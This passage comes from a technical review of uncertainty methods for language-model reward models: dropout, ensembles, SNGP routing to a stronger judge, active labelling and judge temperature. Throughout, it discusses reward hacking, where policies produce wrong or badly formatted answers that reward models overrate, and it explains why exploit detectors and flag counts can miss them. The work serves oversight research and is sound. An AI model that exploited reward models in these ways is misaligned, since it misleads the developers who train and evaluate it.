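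The middle row is the most informative because it ignores the reward model's score. Picking the response with the lowest prediction error, meaning the one most familiar to the predictor, beat the reward model on every benchmark and beat the combination on two of them. A pure measure of uncertainty about the reward shouldn't do this, since knowing that a score is unreliable doesn't tell you which answer is right. The prediction error must itself have been a fairly good measure of quality. This is plausible in school mathematics, where the policy usually gets the answer right, so typical answers are usually correct.

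The penalty also had to be strong to help much. With a weight of 0.2 on the prediction error and 0.8 on the reward, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 72.5%, hardly better than with the reward alone. Reversing the weights raised it to 81.0%. The good results thus come from a rule that relies mostly on familiarity and uses the reward as a correction.

Yu and colleagues also trained a predictor on the features of a random network instead of the reward model's. This did much worse, with accuracy at n = 512 no higher than 74.9% at any weight, so penalising just any kind of novelty is not enough. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave lower accuracy at n = 512, between 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a powerful predictor also reproducing the features of strange responses, which then no longer stand out.

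Their theory assumes that the reward model is wrong only in directions of feature space that the predictor's training data don't cover, and that true quality doesn't depend on those directions. The penalty then removes nearly all of the loss as n grows. But when the features are independent, plain best-of-n also keeps improving with n under these assumptions, only more slowly. True quality doesn't decline, as with the random noise that Gao and colleagues considered. The theorem therefore supports the penalty but doesn't describe the decline found in the experiments.

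### Exploits or unfamiliar formatting

The policy was prompted to put its final answer on the last line after four hash marks. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a long, wrong answer about laundry lacked this line, but the reward model ranked it first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer about a pet shop had the line, but the reward model ranked it 976th. The penalty moved it up to first.

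Yu and colleagues present these cases as reward exploitation, and in a sense they are, because the reward model scored a detailed style above following instructions. But the penalty may have worked by detecting whether the hash marks were present. Almost all typical GSM8K answers presumably have them, so a response without them would produce unusual features. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues say that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, and that selecting by familiarity alone at least filters out responses in the wrong format.

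The low accuracies are further evidence of this. Meta reports a score of about 48% for this Llama model on the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes, compared with at most 13.6% here. BigBench-Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score far higher than the 1.7% found here. Most likely, many selected responses had no answer that the checker could read. Some may have reached the 1,024-token limit, since the reward model preferred long responses.

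If so, the experiment mostly shows that the penalty stops best-of-n from selecting responses that break a formatting rule. That is useful, but a developer could enforce the rule with one line of code. The harder case is a wrong answer in perfect format. To test it, one could discard all badly formatted responses and check whether the prediction error is still higher on the wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly. The random-network comparison can't settle this because the reward model's features probably represent formatting much better than random features do.

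The predictor's training ends before optimisation begins, so its standard for a familiar response stays fixed. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead uses a reference that changes during optimisation. Its reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. During reinforcement learning, the method calculates a response's uncertainty by comparing these values with those of the most recently scored responses, then subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward. This requires only one model and no stored training data. However, the recent responses come from the policy itself, so an exploit that spreads gradually will soon make up much of the reference and may then no longer receive a high uncertainty.

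### Random masks give the policy another fixed reward

Dropout could also enter the optimisation more simply. A developer could leave it on during scoring and hope that the policy can't exploit a reward model that keeps changing. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why this fails. Let r(y, m) be the score of response y under mask m. The policy maximises the average over both, and the masks don't depend on the response, so

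E over y and m of r(y, m) = E over y of r̄(y), where r̄(y) = E over m of r(y, m).

The function r̄ contains no randomness, so the policy can exploit it like any other fixed reward. Suppose a nonsensical answer scores 8 under nine masks out of ten and −2 under the tenth, while a good answer scores 6 under all of them. The tenth mask lowers the nonsensical answer's average by only one point, to 7, so training still favours it over the good answer.

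When the masks act just before a linear scoring layer, r̄ is exactly the score with dropout off, because each feature's random multiplier averages 1. Leaving dropout on then gives the policy the same objective with noisier rewards. With masks in earlier layers, r̄ can differ from that score, though probably not by much at the usual dropout rates.

This argument is weaker than it may seem, because a fixed reward can still be harder to exploit than the one it replaces. The mean of five separately trained reward models is also fixed, and policies trained on it did better in several experiments. A penalised reward is fixed too. For the two answers above, subtracting one standard deviation lowers the nonsense answer's score from 7 to 4 and leaves the good answer at 6, which reverses their ranking. Averaging separate reward models removes errors that only some of them make. Averaging across dropout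 masks mostly reproduces the score of the single network they came from, including its errors, and discards the spread across masks, which is the only new information.

In best-of-n, the noise from random dropout masks favours the responses whose scores vary most, whereas an uncertainty penalty lowers their scores. Suppose 100 ordinary answers each average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.3 across masks, and one exploit averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2. With dropout off, best-of-n never selects the exploit. With one random mask per answer, the best ordinary answer scores about 4.75, and the exploit beats it roughly 19% of the time.

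### Collapse in image generation

The experiment Jena and colleagues were explaining comes from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which trains image generators by passing gradients back through a reward model. The generators tended to collapse, producing a single high-reward image over and over. To prevent this, the paper added dropout to the reward model, a small network that rates the beauty of an image from 1 to 10. Even very high dropout rates, such as 0.95, did not stop the collapse (Jena and colleagues describe the rates as above 0.95). At a rate of 0.95, only one unit in twenty remains active on each pass, so the reward model would have been very erratic from one image to the next.

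The outcome fits the averaging argument, but it is weak evidence about overrated responses, because the failure was a loss of variety in the images. Jena and colleagues call this reward hacking. They prove that without regularisation, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the image or images with the maximum score. This holds for every reward function, even a perfect one, so a generator could collapse to the single best image without exploiting any error.

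The same researchers also tried adding a reward for differences between the images in a batch, which made the images more varied but less attractive. They measured overfitting to the reward by training on one reward model and testing on another. The best remedy was to multiply the finished LoRA weights by a constant below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original weights. None of these experiments used the variance across dropout masks.

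### Penalising the variance itself

A brief search found no published experiment that uses dropout variance in a language reward model to penalise or flag responses during best-of-n sampling or policy optimisation against that model. The search was too narrow to rule one out. Still, the idea gets little attention in recent work on reward uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues, for instance, name deep ensembles and Bayesian last layers as practical ways to get a distribution over rewards, but don't mention dropout. The evidence found on dropout in language reward models therefore consists of theory and tests on fixed data.

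One could run the missing best-of-n experiment in Yang and colleagues' design by training the 70-million-parameter proxy with dropout and scoring the 12.5 million responses under ten masks. This would take perhaps a day on one modern GPU if the responses average 200 tokens. The gold scores would then show whether subtracting the spread across masks works as well as the Laplace penalty, and whether it works any better than subtracting random numbers of the same size.

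Until someone does this, the closest relative of a dropout penalty with results in reinforcement learning is a method by Ono and colleagues. Like dropout, it needs only the reward model itself and the policy's responses. It assumes that the scoring weights could be wrong by up to ε in any direction, and replaces each response's advantage A with the worst value that this allows. For a response with a positive advantage, the result is

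A − ε · ‖z − z̄‖,

where z and z̄ are, as before, the response's features and the average for its group. For a negative advantage, the method adds the second term instead. A high-scoring response with unusual features therefore gets less encouragement, and a low-scoring one gets less discouragement. The size of ε adapts to each batch.

Ono and colleagues tested their method on Reddit summaries and general instructions, with gold reward models as judges. In most settings it had a higher win rate than AdvPO, an ensemble with a variance penalty, and Dai and colleagues' method, which penalises unsupported tokens. They argue that using a single adversary for all responses, as AdvPO does, makes training uniformly pessimistic, whereas Zhang and colleagues had argued that using a separate worst case for each response is too pessimistic. The results favour Ono and colleagues, but their method changes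 the advantages rather than the rewards, so the two papers don't test quite the same thing.

This is mildly encouraging for dropout, because the method works without any information about how much data supports each weight. Dropout variance lacks that information too. If dropout before the scoring layer uses the same masks for the whole group, the standard deviation of the advantage is

√(p/(1 − p)) · √(Σ wᵢ²(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)²).

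This resembles ‖z − z̄‖, except that each feature counts in proportion to its weight in the score. The difference matters most for features that were rare in training. Suppose a familiar feature has a weight of 2 and an unfamiliar one has a weight of 0.3. A response that exceeds the group average by 2 on the familiar feature has an advantage of 4, and one that exceeds it by 5 on the unfamiliar feature has an advantage of 1.5. With ε = 0.3, Ono and colleagues' method lowers the first advantage to 3.4 and the second to zero. Subtracting one standard deviation of dropout at a rate of 0.1 lowers them to 2.7 and 1.0. At that rate, the subtraction removes a third of any advantage that rests on a single feature, whether the feature is familiar or not.

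## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

Developers can use uncertainty to choose which outputs to check again instead of lowering their reward, so that an odd response that deserves its score can keep it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied this in reinforcement learning in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters for most comparisons between responses and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers.

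### Routing comparisons by uncertainty

Their reward model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary constant in single scores. It estimates uncertainty with SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process), a relative of the Bayesian last layer. The network turns the pair into a feature vector h, and a fixed layer with random weights W and b turns h into D new features:

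φ = √(2s²/D) · cos(Wh + b),

where s² sets their scale. A trained linear layer on φ gives the raw difference g. After training, one more pass over the preference data, with the weights frozen, computes the same matrix H as for a Bayesian last layer, with φ in place of the feature difference. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀH⁻¹φ),

where λ sets its scale, and the final prediction is p = g/u. For a pair close to the training data u is near 1, and it grows with distance from them. Spectral normalisation caps how much each layer can change its input, so that pairs that start out different stay different. This is meant to counter feature collapse.

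If u is at or below a threshold, training uses p. Otherwise, the code sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which judges whether the first response is better, worse or tied, and converts the verdict into a reward difference. The advantage of a response is its average difference from the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose an exploit seems to beat each of three other responses by 5 points, for an advantage of 5. If all three comparisons go to the judge, it rejects the exploit each time, and each verdict counts as a probability of 0.99, the advantage becomes −4.6. An exploit with a low u never reaches the judge and keeps its advantage of 5, so training still reinforces it.

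Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on only 6,766 pairs and tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones written in a more attractive style. For each threshold, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Threshold for u | RewardBench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random |
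|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All sent | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Choosing which comparisons to send to the judge by uncertainty worked better than choosing at random at every threshold. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of comparisons achieved 38% of the improvement that the judge could provide. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 10.7% achieved only 18%, so most of the reward model's mistakes there were on pairs where its uncertainty was not especially high.

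The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so equal numbers of calls don't take equal time. On RewardBench, sending 719 uncertain pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as sending 1,270 random ones. For that same time, accuracy was 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random ones, a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for equal numbers of calls.

Random routing is also an easy baseline to beat. A developer could instead send the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, which requires no uncertainty method. A useful test would measure how much u adds to that.

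The effect on trained policies was small. When 18.3% of comparisons were sent to the judge based on uncertainty, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% without a judge. But sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, worse than no judge, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The experiment shows that routing can improve the reward, but not whether it catches exploits under heavy optimisation, because the policies trained for one pass over about 20,000 prompts and the benchmarks measure general quality.

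### How many flags are right

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs, of which 1% exploit the reward model. A detector flags 80% of the exploits and 5% of everything else. That makes 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of the flags are right. If q is the share of outputs that are exploits, the share of flags that are right is

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.05(1 − q)).

As a successful exploit spreads during training, q rises.

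| Exploits among outputs | Flags per 10,000 outputs | True alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 508 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 575 | 80 | 14% |
| 5% | 875 | 400 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 800 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,250 | 4,000 | 94% |

Individual flags are therefore least reliable early on, when a warning would be most useful. Once nearly every flag is correct, anyone reading a few outputs would notice the problem.

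The total number of flags can reveal a change much sooner. Without exploits, the detector would flag about 500 of 10,000 outputs, with a standard deviation of 22. If 1% of outputs are exploits, it flags 575, which is more than three standard deviations above that, even though six out of seven flags are wrong. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the count would rise from 50 to 57.5, with a standard deviation of 7, so a developer working with small batches has to combine several to detect the change.

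The number of flags can also rise without any exploits. If the policy improves by writing in a new way, and the false alarm rate goes from 5% to 6%, the detector produces about 100 extra flags. Zhai and colleagues saw something like this with ordinary LoRA ensembles, whose uncertainty rose steeply while the responses were still good.

Someone has to read flagged outputs to tell the two cases apart, and an exploit rate of 14% is quite good for this purpose. Fifty flagged outputs would contain about seven exploits and almost certainly at least one, while fifty random outputs would have only a 39% chance of containing any. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain responses to human annotators and adding the labels to the preference data, which would also help repair the reward model.

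The assumed detector is much better than anything in the tests on fixed data. If uncertainty and error were normally distributed and the exploits were the worst 1% of errors, catching 80% of the exploits with so few false alarms would require a correlation of about 0.8. With Gleave and Irving's best correlation, 0.36, flagging 500 outputs would catch about 23 of the 100 exploits, so fewer than 5% of the flagged outputs would be exploits.

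The table also assumes the detector catches 80% of whatever exploit spreads. Real detectors probably catch some kinds of exploit nearly always and others almost never. If the policy settles on a kind the detector misses, such as the lists that all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated, the count could stay near 500 while the exploit spreads to half the outputs.

### Choosing what people label

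Researchers used reward uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people long before they used it to route outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents in simulated robotics and Atari games from people's choices between short video clips. They trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this selection method a crude approximation and found that it made learning worse in some tasks.

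Later work often uses a measure called information gain. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, define it as

(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of each model's prediction).

Two reward models might both predict a preference probability of 0.5 on one pair of responses, but predict 0.1 and 0.9 on another. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so the first term, the entropy of the average, is 1 bit for both. The second term, the average entropy of the individual predictions, is 1 bit for the first pair and 0.47 for the second, which leaves information gains of 0 and 0.53 bits. The first pair is contentious, but the models agree on it, so a label would not show which of them is right.

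Zhou and Biyik compared five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 labelled comparisons per task and reward networks of two 64-unit layers. The methods included dropout, an ensemble, a Laplace approximation and their own, which tracks a Gaussian over 200 combinations of weights. Of the three selection rules they tried, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with every method. Their own method learned the preferences with the fewest labels, but policies trained on the resulting reward models performed similarly across all the methods.

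The main applied use of MC dropout for preferences is by Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. *RewardUQ* took its dropout model from this work. To decide which prompts deserve labels, Mehta and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts and generate several answers to each.
2. Compute the log probability of every token under several dropout masks. The mean and the spread give each answer a high and a low estimate.
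3. Convert these into upper and lower bounds on the probability that the answer beats a typical answer from the original model.
4. For each prompt, subtract the highest lower bound from the highest upper bound, and get labels for the prompts where the difference is largest.

The last step ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the best answer. Suppose a prompt has one answer with bounds of 0.80 to 0.85 and another with bounds of 0.10 to 0.70. The second is very uncertain but can't be the best, so the prompt scores 0.05. A prompt whose two answers have bounds of 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.4.

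Mehta and colleagues tested this in eight combinations of models and datasets, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers with those of the original model. The dropout method did better than choosing prompts at random, especially later in training, but Mehta and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy, and they could run only a few repetitions. On quiz questions where a wrong answer is worse than none, the dropout method also learned to abstain more often when its answer would have been wrong, although it rarely abstained.

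This is encouraging for dropout, because the method used masks that the model had trained with, and the spread helped choose something useful. But the comparison was with random prompts, not with another uncertainty estimate, so it doesn't show that dropout was the right choice. The theoretical guarantee covers a version that uses kernel regression, not dropout.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also takes uncertainty from the model being trained, and argues that different language models need different labels. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in DPO when the policy kept generating new responses, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. Active selection clearly helped only a fragile 2-billion-parameter model. Some of that model's runs collapsed with random pairs, and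 with one of the judges it lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks, compared with no loss under active selection.

Their rule first picked prompts on which the policy's answers had high entropy, which is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty about preferences. A request for a poem has thousands of reasonable answers, so entropy can be high even if the model predicts people's preferences perfectly. The result agrees with Gleave and Irving's earlier failure to beat random selection, but it provides little evidence about disagreement between dropout masks or reward models.

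In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did use epistemic uncertainty, which they estimated with an ensemble of small heads. For each prompt, they chose two responses from those of 30 models for a language-model judge to label. They then used the labels to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

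| Pairs chosen | Policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs clearly hurt the policy. For the reward model, it was slightly better than random choice, but by less than the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The reward model did best when pairs were chosen for the largest difference between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the clearer training signal from pairs of very different quality. Asking the judge about all 30 responses and pairing the best with the worst also worked well, so the quality gap probably mattered more than the uncertainty.

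Active selection saved labels in mathematics. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution. An ensemble of heads predicted whether each step was correct. A stronger language model labelled a solution only if the ensemble was uncertain about some step up to the first predicted error, meaning that the average prediction was between 0.05 and 0.95 or the heads' standard deviation exceeded 0.005. With half the labels, the model found the first wrong step as well as one trained on all 100,000 solutions. It scored 3.3 points higher than a model trained on the same number of randomly selected labelled solutions.

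Using the average prediction and the disagreement among predictions together worked better than using either alone. For preferences, an average near 0.5 may only mean that people disagree. A step in a proof is normally right or wrong, so an average near 0.5 means the model is uncertain, and training on a label can improve it. This may be why active selection helped here and so often fails on preferences.

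### What each method costs

The table compares the methods for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 final features. The Laplace figure is based on Lin and colleagues' estimate.

| Method | Extra passes per response | Extra memory | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout throughout, ten masks | 10 | Almost none | None, if preference training uses dropout |
| Dropout before the scoring layer | 0 | Almost none | None, if preference training uses dropout |
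| Five separate reward models | 4 | Four models | Four full runs |
| Five LoRA adapters | 4 | Four adapters | Four adapter runs |
| Twenty small heads | 0 | About 11 million weights | The heads only |
| Bayesian last layer | 0 | A matrix of 17 million entries | One pass over the preference data |
| Laplace over adapters | About 3.4 | An approximate covariance matrix | One pass with gradients |

Among the methods that cover more than the last layer, dropout throughout the network needs the least memory and preparation but the most compute per response. That makes it a good choice for a small audit. For scoring every response in a long run, five adapters would need less than half the extra compute, and the resulting models would at least have been trained separately.

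The number of passes doesn't capture all the computation a method needs. SNGP adds almost no computation to a pass, but Xu and colleagues' reward model processes responses in pairs. Four responses make 12 ordered pairs, each twice as long as a single response, so the model processes about six times as much text as one that scores each response separately. In active learning, retraining often takes most of the computation. Zhou and Biyik retrained their ensemble on all earlier comparisons after each new label, while their own method updated only on the newest comparison and ran about five times as fast. They say it is unclear whether their method would work for reward models the size of language models.

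Estimating uncertainty also uses compute that could go to more judge calls. Suppose one judge call takes as much compute as 50 passes of the reward model. Running ten dropout masks on every comparison would then take as much compute as sending another 20% of comparisons to the judge. Choosing those comparisons at random would raise accuracy on RM-Bench by about 4 points. With 26.7% of comparisons sent, SNGP's advantage over random routing was 3.1 points, so an estimate of that quality would easily justify one pass per comparison but not ten.

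### When the judge is a language model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to supply the reward, and choosing the judge's temperature is much like choosing whether to leave dropout on. At temperature zero, the judge's verdicts are nearly repeatable, while at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities, so repeated calls can disagree. Suppose that in ten samples per pair, the judge favours answer A six times on one pair and all ten times on another. At temperature zero, it would probably return A for both, which would hide the difference in how consistently it favours A.

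Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four commercial judges at that setting. The rate at which verdicts changed between identical runs ranged from 0.13% for one judge to 5–10% for another, and was about 40% on close calls. How much verdicts vary therefore depends heavily on the judge model and how its provider runs it.

Temperature affects the spread of scores, just as the dropout rate does. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the average scores and the true level of sycophancy was about 0.88 at all three temperatures. A standard deviation of 1 is therefore little evidence of how reliable a judge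 is unless it is compared with the spread on other outputs at the same temperature.

Disagreement among samples matters for a reward mainly if it predicts that the judge is wrong, and the recent evidence on this is indirect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a judge classify 774 agent reports, eight times each, by how they described incomplete work. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. Of the other 69, 43 were split over whether the agent had claimed to finish or had merely failed to mention the unfinished work. People might well disagree about such cases too, so much of this disagreement looks aleatoric.

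*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Its method predicts how a group of experts would split on an item, and uses existing expert labels to learn how far to trust the judge's prediction. In a test with simulated dice, where the true answers were known, the judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error. On a dataset of real human disagreement, selecting items by epistemic uncertainty made better use of expert labels than selecting by total uncertainty, but did no better than a simple rule based on counts. Total disagreement among samples would have the same weakness as total uncertainty, since it doesn't distinguish contentious items from ones the judge doesn't understand.

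Repeated samples also come from one set of weights, so they share its biases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge's verdicts at temperature 1 were 86% consistent, but that different judges agreed only 76% of the time. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can do so in most of its samples. *Pinned and Still Unstable* checked 15 expected rankings of one system above another, and found that 12 held when the main judge was rerun but only 8 held for every judge. Resampling one judge misses errors that a different judge would reveal, just as comparing reward models from the same pretraining run does.

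Different judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate commercial models, even those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language-model judges 84 cases that a cheaper kind of model had got wrong with high confidence. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of the repeats may reflect cases on which the human raters disagreed, but others occurred where the raters had been unanimous.

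None of these results directly compares the disagreement among one judge's samples with its errors on individual outputs. They do suggest that it is reasonable to send an output to a person when the verdict is split, mainly because a split often marks a close call. Unanimity is weaker evidence that the verdict is right. If a policy learns a style that the judge reliably overrates, all eight samples will probably favour it. A developer with enough compute for eight full judgements would probably learn more by running some of them on a different model, and by having people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.
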